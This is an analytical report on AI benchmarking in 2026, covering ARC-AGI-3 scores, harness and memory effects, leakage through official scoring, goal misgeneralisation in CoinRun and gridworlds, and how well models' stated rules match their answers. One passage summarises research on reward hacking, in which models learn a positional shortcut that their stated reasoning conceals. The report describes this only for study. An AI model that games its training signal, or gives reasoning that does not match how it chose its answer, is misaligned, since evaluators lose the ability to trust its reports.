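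That condition caused a problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a data retention requirement. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because they would expose its private tasks to that requirement. It said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. The official list now has scores for Fable 5 on the first two ARC versions but none on ARC-AGI-3. The refusal protected the newest tasks but left the benchmark without a score for a leading model just as results were starting to rise.

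How much of a game-based test is exposed depends on how well the model plays. Sending a static puzzle reveals the whole question at once, but an agent playing a game receives frames only from the levels it reaches. The models of March 2026 would therefore have received little of the semi-private set, while a model that completes every game receives frames from every level.

Even with zero data retention, information about the test can leak slowly through official scores, because a company can see from each one whether its latest changes helped. Between March and November, OpenAI received scores on the same benchmark for six successive generations, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2. Without storing any games, it could have learned which training methods raise the score. ARC Prize tells providers not to use its tests as a development tool, but it can't stop them from learning from the results. Its longer-term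 answer is to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

### From 0% to 97.1% on one game

A harness can supply knowledge that the model lacks. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built one around a large reasoning model. A full record of the game soon becomes too long for the model to read, so the harness lets the model run Python code that searches its earlier moves and extracts what it needs. *ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores for Claude Opus 4.6:

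| Game | No harness | Duke harness |
|---|---|---|
| A version of TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model played TR87 almost as efficiently as people, so it could read the grids and use the controls. Poor perception alone can't explain why it scored zero without the harness.

These two figures are poor evidence for the Foundation's further conclusion that harnesses engineered for games their developers have seen do not carry over to unseen ones. According to the paper, the researchers worked with three other games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and had no access to the rest of the public set at the time, so TR87 was also unseen, and the harness worked there. BP35 is also one of the hardest public games for people, with only two completing it in 14 plays, so its difficulty could explain the second zero. The safer conclusion is that the harness helped greatly in some new games and failed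 in at least one.

Later harnesses raised scores across the whole public set. In a run labelled "cold" on Agno's scoreboard, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. The developers could study all 25 games before they finished their software, so this score is no evidence of how it would do on hidden games. Adding components to a harness doesn't always help, and one winning entry in the competition's first milestone had its best run with all the extra components switched off.

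To find out what a harness contributes, a builder should finish it before looking at the test games, then run the same model on all of them with and without the harness. If people keep adjusting the harness after seeing the results, the test games become training games for it, even if the model never learns from them.

### The dispute over memory

The harness can also limit a model. ARC Prize designed its original harness to be minimal, with the same short prompt for every model and no tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this harness had caused GPT-5.6 Sol to lose information about what it was doing.

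The model reasons privately before each action, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after the action. The model could still read its past moves and the brief notes with them, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64 × 64 grid takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids. The sixth level of vc33 takes about 50 actions, so the model would lose the start of the level before reaching the end.

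OpenAI changed two settings. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and "compaction" summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, the score roughly tripled and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

People who compare 7.8% with 38.3% are mixing two sets of games:

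| Games | Official harness | OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| 25 public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| 55 semi-private | 7.8% | No published score |

The like-for-like gain is 25 points, or a factor of 2.9. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also compares scores across sets when it puts the 38.3% ahead of Opus 5's 30.2%, an official score on hidden games. If the same factor applied to the semi-private set, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 22% there and remain behind Opus 5. This is a rough estimate, but it shows why the headline doesn't follow from the figures.

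The original prompt had caused a related problem. It hinted that models could leave themselves notes by telling them that their entire reply would be carried to the next turn. After testing Claude Opus 4.8, the Foundation decided that the hint had been too subtle and changed the prompt to invite such notes explicitly. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. Some of the difference between scores before and after June may therefore come from this one-sentence change to the prompt.

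### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

By September, the Foundation was using two harnesses and reporting them separately. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives semi-private scores for both:

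| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, and the effect of the harness depends on the setting. In the Standard harness, more effort raises the score considerably. This may be because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again, and thinking longer at each turn partly compensates. Astra scored close to the maximum at every setting in the table when its reasoning was retained. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean little.

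These results independently support OpenAI's general point that how memory is handled can change a score dramatically, but they don't confirm OpenAI's exact figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model. Astra's runs also cost less with the Provider Adapter, at $17,000 to $19,000 compared with $26,000 to $48,000, so a larger budget doesn't explain the higher score.

### One harness or each company's own

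A uniform harness makes scores easier to compare. If every company uses its own settings, a difference between two scores may come from the settings instead of the models, and a company can raise its score by spending more on tuning. The Foundation also argued in its paper that a generally intelligent system should not need task-specific help with a new task. The people the Foundation tested received no strategies and had no outside tools.

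But the human players kept their memories. A player who works out that a certain key rotates a block can still remember why she thought so on the next turn. Removing a model's reasoning after every action gives it a handicap that people didn't have, which makes the comparison less fair. The same software also affects models unequally, because a model trained to rely on retained reasoning will lose more than one that habitually writes notes in its replies. The Decoder also describes a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features already available for Claude.

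In his reply to OpenAI, reported by The Decoder, Chollet draws a sensible line. He rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are available to all users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledges that different settings may make comparisons unequal, but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and cost. Outsiders can easily check whether a setting is available to everyone, but will find it much harder to establish whether a company developed it with puzzle games in mind.

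Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's top score relied on a proprietary harness that rival developers couldn't use, and that its record scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation. The first criticism is fair for comparisons between companies. The second doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the Provider Adapter, which changes how the model keeps and summarises its earlier work. Giving the model a strategy guide for the games would be much more objectionable than improving its memory.

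The line between model and harness also moves over time. *ARC-AGI-3* cites chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out intermediate steps before answering. It began as an outside technique, and OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. A rule that allows only "the model itself" would have excluded the technique at first and accepted it later.

For most purposes, the best solution is to publish both scores, with the same tasks and reasoning effort. A uniform harness helps readers compare models under the same conditions, while a company's general settings are a better guide to what its customers get. To measure the effect of a distribution shift, the harness also has to stay the same on the original and altered tasks, or the generalisation gap will include the effect of changing the harness.

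### Scores from March to November 2026

These official scores on hidden games come from ARC Prize's list and its reports on individual models, including *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The table leaves out some smaller models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok-4.20 (beta) | 0.10% | Original prompt, revised score |
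| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | Original prompt, revised score |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% | Original prompt, revised score |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Original prompt, revised score |
| Before June | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Original prompt |
| Before June | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Original prompt |
| About June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Prompt under revision |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Private reasoning discarded |
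| July 16 | Grok 4.5 | 0.32% | Harness not listed |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | High effort only |
| August 11 | Grok 4.6 | 2.11% | Harness not listed |
| September 2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.00% | Harness not listed |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard, maximum effort |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter, high effort |
| September 21 | Grok 4.7 | 10.05% | Harness not listed |
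| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | Harness not listed |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% | Harness not listed |
| October 7 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.82% | Harness not listed |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Harness not listed |
| October 17 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 5.81% | Harness not listed |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Harness not listed |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Harness not listed |
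| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Harness not listed |

The list gives GPT-6 99.95%, which matches its Provider Adapter score, not its Standard score. The other near-perfect scores may also come from Provider Adapters, so comparing them with the July results could overstate how much the models improved. For Astra, the choice of harness changed the score by more points than the entire improvement from March to late July.

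Smaller models scored far below the leaders on ARC-AGI-3, so this interactive benchmark could still separate models after the leaders had reached its ceiling. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%.

The 2026 competition will provide a different check because it uses the fully private games. Entries close on November 2, and results are due on December 4. *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers a grand prize of $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%. A high score there would be harder to attribute to a leak, though developers may still have practised on similar games.

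The Foundation also plans to replace the benchmark with a new version each year through a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), which summarises an interview with co-founder Mike Knoop. The second version appeared in March 2025 and the third in March 2026, so the fourth would be due around March 2027.

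## When failure does not show a lack of robustness

A low score on an altered or new task may mean that the agent relied on a habit that worked only in training, but there are at least four other explanations. The new task may be harder for anyone. The agent may misread the input, or the software through which it plays may hinder it. Its training may also have left open which of several goals it should pursue, so that it does something sensible that the tester didn't want. Each explanation needs its own control:

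| Rival explanation | Control | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The new task is harder for anyone | Train a fresh agent on the variant, and test people on both versions | They do about as well on the variant as on the original |
| The agent misreads the input | Present the same content in another format | The score stays just as low |
| The interface hinders the agent | Run the original task through the same interface, then change the memory or controls | The agent does well on the original, and the changes don't help on the variant |
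| Training never settled the goal | State the goal and the rules outright | The agent still fails |

Testing both a fresh agent and people is worthwhile, because some of the simplified Atari games from Delfosse and colleagues were easy for people but too hard for a fresh agent to learn. A score that stays low in a second format is also weak evidence of a lack of robustness unless the agent can describe the input correctly, because it may be unable to read either format.

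A small reinforcement-learning agent can't read instructions, so the tester can retrain it briefly on the variant instead of stating the rules. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) provisionally count a model as capable of a task if it can learn the task quickly compared with learning it from scratch.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on a grid game in which the player has to reach a flag, and the flag always stands in the top right corner. A tester moves the flag in 100 new levels, and the agent's success rate falls from 90% to 30%. The tester then runs the controls:

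| Condition | Original levels | Moved flag |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 90% | 30% |
| Fresh copy trained on moved flags | – | 84% |
| People | 95% | 94% |
| Grid as a list of coordinates | 92% | 37% |
| Full record of earlier moves | 90% | 31% |
| Prompt adds "reach the flag, wherever it is" | 91% | 76% |

The list of coordinates narrows the gap only from 60 points to 55, and the full record of moves makes almost no difference. The extra sentence in the prompt raises the score on moved flags by 46 points. It barely changes the score on the original levels, so it isn't just a better prompt in general. The loss splits into three parts:

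90 − 30 = (90 − 84) + (84 − 76) + (76 − 30) = 6 + 8 + 46.

About 6 points of the drop reflect a harder task, and 46 reflect an unclear goal. Only the remaining 8 might reflect a real weakness in reaching flags in unfamiliar places. With 100 levels per condition, the standard error of that 8-point difference is about 5.6 points, so it could easily be chance. The tester shouldn't report that the agent can't reach a moved flag, but anyone who uses the agent without the extra sentence will still get the 30% success rate.

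Testing one control at a time can miss problems that occur together. If an agent misreads the grid and also has the wrong goal, fixing either problem alone may leave its score at 30%. The tester should therefore add a condition that combines all the controls.

### Misreading a puzzle or failing to solve it

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to measure how much of models' trouble with ARC-style puzzles comes from misreading the pictures. They split the work into two stages. First, a model describes each picture in words without seeing the others, so it can't compare an input with its output and give away the rule. Then a model tries to solve the puzzle using both the descriptions and the pictures.

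The tests used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a smaller version of ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the model sees two groups of drawings and decides which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, it sees which objects make a board light up and predicts what other combinations will do.

| Puzzles and solver | Pictures only | Pictures and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
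| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 with GPT-4o's descriptions | 22.0% | 82.5% |

The last row is the strongest evidence for their view. LLaVA-1.5 is a much weaker model than GPT-4o, yet with GPT-4o's descriptions of the pictures it came fairly close to the 93% that GPT-4o scored on its own. Apparently it could reason well enough to solve most of these puzzles once it had those descriptions.

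The researchers also read the models' explanations and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. They concluded that about 80% of failures came from perception. These are the results for 50 Mini-ARC tasks:

| Outcome | Pictures only | Pictures and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 13 |
| Perception error | 39 | 24 |
| Reasoning error | 5 | 13 |

The descriptions removed 15 perception errors, but correct answers rose by only 7, while reasoning errors rose by 8. In many tasks, misreading had hidden a reasoning problem, so the 80% figure overstates how many failures better perception alone would fix.

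Wang and colleagues go too far in attributing the whole gain to perception. They reason that the descriptions don't make the rule any easier to infer, but their prompts tell the describing model to attend to features that people naturally notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. These instructions supply some of the core knowledge priors that the puzzles assume, and they may help a model decide what matters as well as what is there. The models are also old, and none of the three sets is ARC-AGI itself.

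When the model receives the grid as numbers, poor vision can't explain a low score, but shapes are harder to recognise because a vertical line becomes single digits spread over several rows. Wang and colleagues point out that people also find the puzzles far harder in this form. If people see coloured pictures and models receive digits, some of the gap between their scores may come from the format.

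*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) controls for format more directly. It gives reasoning models ConceptARC tasks as text and as images, varying their reasoning effort and access to Python tools, and compares the models with people. It also examines the rules that models and people state, since a rule can fit the examples without being the one the designer intended.

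### GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in 160 runs

A record of an agent's moves and comments may help show whether it misread a game, misunderstood it or forgot what it had learned, which a score can't show. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, covers 160 game records from these two models. The team wrote a correct strategy for each game and asked coding agents to compare it with what the model wrote at each step. They then looked for patterns across games and checked the findings by hand.

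Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how it helped reach the goal. In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had identified the action that turned the container, and by step 6 it had observed another apply paint, but it never combined the two into a plan.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and CoinRun. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, the game about fitting a key to a door, for Breakout and scored 0%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its comment that the game might have "bricks at the top and a paddle". The model based its theory of the whole game on a slight visual resemblance and wasted actions on moves that made sense only in Breakout.

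Even winning a level didn't mean that a model had understood it. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while mistakenly believing that a click teleported its character. On the next level, which required pushing and matching shapes, Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered. ARC Prize found that Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, without settling on any.

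Two checks help interpret these failures. Six of 13 people finished ls20, so the game isn't too hard for everyone. Opus described cd82's controls correctly, so misreading can't fully explain why it failed that game.

The interface is harder to rule out as a cause of failure. In ar25, Opus discovered at step 227 that it could move the axis of a mirror, then turned to imaginary rules about punching holes. If the harness discarded old messages in these runs, as OpenAI found it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus had lost most of its early observations by then. A memory problem might also partly explain why GPT-5.5 kept reopening settled questions.

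ARC Prize could test this by giving the models its written strategies and letting them play again. If they still failed, ignorance of the rules couldn't be the main reason. Agents have played well from written manuals, which suggests that some models would improve greatly.

The analysis doesn't report how many runs had each kind of failure, so it can't show how much each kind contributed to the low scores. Later models score far higher than these two and may fail in other ways.

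### What stated reasoning can establish

A model's comments can show that it had certain information. For example, a model that correctly writes at step 4 that an action turns the container has almost certainly registered the turn. The absence of such a comment is much weaker evidence that the model missed the turn, because a model can use information without mentioning it.

Comments are less reliable evidence of why the model acted. GPT-5.5 may have written about Breakout while something else determined its moves. A tester can check whether the moves fit the theory, for example whether the model tried to steer an object like a paddle. A better test is to tell the model that the game isn't Breakout and change nothing else. If it makes the same moves, the Breakout theory probably wasn't the reason for them.

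*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) studies models whose answers don't match their reasoning. In its biased training set, the correct answer is always option A. Every example is factually correct, but the models learn to choose answers by position. A tester who read only the reasoning could miss this shortcut.

GPT-5.5's comments come from different runs than its official score. The model returned no reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize used a separate "analysis mode" that asked for more explicit descriptions. Asking the model to interpret the game at each step may have encouraged it to name games it knew.

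### The moved coin in CoinRun

A small game-playing agent makes no comments, so the tester has to infer its goal from where it goes. In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left of a level and the coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and monsters in between that end the level if the character touches them. The coin is the only source of reward, and *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, deliberately placed the coin at the end of every level.

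In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied what an agent learns to pursue when the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested them with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This is a clear case of goal misgeneralisation. The reward had been correct throughout, since the agents had only ever received it for reaching the coin.

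The agent might have learned to go to the wall instead of to go right, since the coin always lay beside a wall in training. To tell these goals apart, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, which fits "go right" much better.

PPO also trains a critic, which estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the coin's presence made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. In the test with the passable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall. The critic had therefore learned to associate the wall with reward, while the policy had learned to go right.

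### Why competence and goal need separate scores

The share of coins collected doesn't show whether an agent lacks skill or has the wrong goal. Here are two hypothetical agents on 100 levels with moved coins:

| Agent | Gets the coin | Misses it but reaches the end | Dies or gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| B | 55 | 5 | 40 |

Agent A moves well but often goes to the wrong place, while Agent B mainly struggles to survive. More practice at avoiding monsters would help B, but it would mostly make A better at reaching the wrong place.

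Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure. On levels like those in training, they recorded how often an agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end. On levels with a randomly placed coin, they recorded how often it missed the coin and reached the end. They also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident.

That last comparison matters. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in a similar way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a simple policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small lead could come from avoiding monsters and holes, so its score may not show partial success. In one example, it jumped against the right-hand wall forever while the coin was in view behind the agent.

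The two kinds of failure can also have very different consequences. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned in training to follow an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which normally does little or no harm. When they replaced the expert with a guide that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and lost more and more points.

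### Was "go right" a mistake?

Someone could defend the CoinRun agent by pointing out that "go right" fitted its training data as well as "get the coin". On this view, the agent learned what it was taught, and the tester then judged it by a goal it was never given.

This is largely right as a defence of the learning algorithm. Langosco and colleagues themselves say that their training levels didn't fully specify the goal. In such cases, the result depends on which goals are easier for the algorithm to learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that two goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it.

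The defence succeeds completely in another of Langosco's experiments. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither object had earned a reward in training, so there was no correct choice unless the designer had already decided that shape mattered more than colour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how often maze agents pick one object over another in such choices and compares the results with predictions from a model based on their training.

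CoinRun is different because the designers did have an intended goal, and the coin was still there in the test. They could find out which goal the agent had learned by moving the coin, but not from its training score. Anyone who plans to use the agent needs to know which goal it learned, whether or not the algorithm is at fault. We can conclude that this training didn't establish the intended goal, but not that the agent was unable to reach moved coins.

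The defence is weaker when training did contain evidence that could separate the goals. In a gridworld by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns points for apples and loses them when monsters catch it. Shields protect it but earn nothing. The agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, and then played for 200 steps. After the monsters had gone, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. It had eaten some apples in training and had never been rewarded for a shield, so the training data contained evidence that distinguished the two goals. Agents trained on 100 or 200 steps behaved as intended, which rules out the difficulty of the longer task as an explanation.

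Stating the rule may not be enough either. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an older language model, ten example calculations in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values before answering. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known.

### Training with a few moved coins

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. When only 2% of the training levels were like this, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often, and a larger share helped more. The algorithm could therefore learn to pursue the coin when its position varied in training. But these agents had seen moved coins before, so the test was no longer fully outside their training distribution.

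Exceptions may not help as much if they stay close to the usual pattern. In a maze game, researchers first kept the cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go there. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent still used the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why training may not teach an agent the intended goal when few levels distinguish it from an unintended one. Suppose each level's return ranges from 0 to 1, and the two goals conflict in 2% of training levels. An agent that always pursues the unintended goal can do perfectly in the other 98%, so it loses at most 0.02 in average return. If training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may produce this agent. The argument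 shows only that this can happen, however, and in CoinRun 2% was enough to make a large difference.

They propose to keep choosing training levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese then trains on more levels where the cheese is away from the corner. In their gridworld experiments, this made goal misgeneralisation less common but didn't always prevent it.

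Armstrong and colleagues tried to clarify the agent's goal after the original training. Their company's algorithm, ACE, used images from 50 levels with moved coins, without any rewards, to produce two guesses about the goal, and a person chose the right one. After 100,000 more training steps with that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. The company was evaluating its own proprietary method, and the extra training means the result doesn't measure zero-shot robustness. But it suggests that one human choice can resolve an ambiguity about the goal that remains after training on 100,000 levels.

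A test builder can make this kind of ambiguity easier to detect by placing every coin away from the usual route, which would separate the two goals in far more levels than random placement did. With random placement, the policy that only moved right collected more than half of the coins, and in those levels both goals led to the same result.

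## When success does not show robustness

A success can be as ambiguous as a failure. In more than half of the CoinRun levels with a moved coin, an agent could ignore the coin and still collect it by running right. Similarly, a solver can answer a puzzle correctly using a rule its designer didn't intend, and the answer alone won't show which rule the solver used.

### The colour in the middle

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour of the middle one. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer but stated a different rule, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Its rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. Here are both rules applied to three invented rows:

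| Row | Middle cell | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 6 1 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 2 4 | 2 | 4 |

The two rules give different answers only in the third row. If the demonstrations and the test all resemble the first two rows, a solver using either rule gets full marks.

*ARCANA* (2026), a set of similar puzzles, adds or changes examples until only one rule fits, but this doesn't always work. In one of its clock puzzles, "rotate the pointer on the right dial" and "rotate the hour hand" may both fit every example, so *ARCANA* uses the hour hand as the more natural rule for people. That choice determines which answer counts as correct, but if both rules lead to that answer, getting it right doesn't show which rule the solver used.

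### Asking models to state their rules

The Claude example comes from a study that first appeared in 2025 as *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave all 480 ConceptARC test inputs to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, as either numbers or images. Each model had one attempt to produce the output grid and state its rule in words.

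The team then sorted the rules by hand. An "intended" rule captures the designer's idea, an "unintended" one fits the demonstrations in some other way, and an "incorrect" one doesn't fit them. When four people independently classified 192 rules, any two of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. For comparison, the team classified rules that people had written in the original ConceptARC study. The table shows the rules behind correct grids, with the models on medium reasoning effort and able to run Python code:

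| Solver and format | Correct grids | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, numbers | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, numbers | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, numbers | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
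| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

When o3 received the grids as numbers, it scored slightly higher than people, but 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% for people. The size of that difference is uncertain because the team couldn't classify almost a fifth of the human rules. Leaving those out raises the human figure to 9%, and it would be 26% if all of them were unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely. People saw the grids as images, and nobody has tested whether they would use similar shortcuts with numbers.

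The original human study collected no rules for wrong answers, but the models stated rules for those too, so we can calculate how often each model stated the intended rule overall. When the grids were given as numbers, o3 and Claude both stated the intended rule for about 57% of the test inputs, although o3's accuracy was 20 points higher. About half of that lead came from o3 applying intended rules more reliably, and the other half came from it producing more correct grids while stating other rules. A reader who saw only the accuracy would probably conclude that o3 understood many more of the concepts.

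With images, accuracy instead understates how often the models found the intended rule. All three models stated that rule more often than they produced the right grid (40.0% versus 29.2% for o3, and 23.5% versus 5.8% for Gemini). They often understood the puzzle but got details such as the grid size wrong.

A stated rule may not be the one the model used. The rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the model used the rule to produce the grid.

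A rule based on arbitrary colour numbers stops working when the numbering changes, even if the rule is arguably not a mistake. Sorting is a reasonable idea for a solver that receives only numbers, and the researchers don't call such unintended rules incorrect. In a preliminary test, they replaced each digit with a punctuation mark and gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation puzzles from the first two ARC versions. Over two runs, its average accuracy fell from 79% to 65% on the first version and from 23% to 15% on the second. The researchers suspect that training on ARC tasks had made the model depend on the usual digits. A grid of punctuation marks may also be harder to read, so shuffling the ten digits would be a cleaner test.

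### Using one rule in several ways

The follow-up with 2026 models tests whether a model can use a rule in different ways. For each of the 400 public training tasks in the first ARC version, Beger and colleagues asked five models to do five things with the rule:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new example
- repair a faulty example
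- work backwards from an output to a possible input

Each request came in a fresh conversation, and a model passed a task only if it succeeded at all five. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Correct output grid | All five uses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% |

Kimi produced the fewest correct grids of the five models but matched Claude when it had to use the rules in other ways. Each model passed between 1% and 8% of the new P-ARC tasks.

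Passing five checks is harder than passing one, whatever the checks measure. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each check would pass all five only 59% of the time. To see whether variety mattered, the researchers took 20 tasks that GPT-5.4 had already passed in full and compared checking five different uses once each with checking a single use five times. The first method exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials and the second in 20.2%. Because repetition alone exposed failures about four-fifths as often, much of the drop seems to come from unreliability rather than from a gap that only new uses can reveal.

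The paper also reports that models contradict their own rules. When a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer elsewhere, its answer agreed with its program only 21.1% of the time. This figure is less striking than it seems, because a wrong answer must disagree with a fully correct program. A more useful measure is how often a model writes a correct program and still fails elsewhere. The lowest pass rate for programs was 57%, so MiniMax wrote a correct program but failed at another use of the rule on at least 36% of the tasks.

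A simpler check is to give each task more test inputs. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, used a generator to make 1,600 new tasks, each with ten test inputs, for ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open-weight models they tested, got 63.5% of the inputs right. It solved at least one input in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%.

The model would have solved all ten inputs in about 63% of the tasks if it either knew each rule perfectly or never got it right, and in about 1% if each answer were an independent gamble. The real figure suggests that the model often had a rule that worked for only some inputs, or made slips in applying the right one. Even a solver that knows the rule gets all ten right only 60% of the time if it makes a mistake on 5% of inputs. The researchers checked every task by hand but report no human scores, so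 it's unclear how many tasks a careful person would complete without an error.

### A small model that knows only ARC

A solver that applies its rules reliably may still be unable to do anything else. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model has. The company trained it from scratch on ARC-related data alone. It can't read an instruction or play a game because its vocabulary has only 14 symbols, ten for the colours and four to mark where rows, grids and sequences begin or end.

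The small model still solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC's first version, with two attempts at each. Training and testing it took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. OpenAI's preview of o3 also scored 76% at its cheaper setting, but on the semi-private tasks, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Several choices in its design suit these puzzles in particular:

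1. Each cell comes with its row and column, so the model doesn't have to work out the shape of the grid from a string of symbols.
2. The developers recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged the training grids, which discourages rules based on one colour or direction.
3. The model learns to predict four symbols ahead instead of one. This raised its score from about 70% to 76%.
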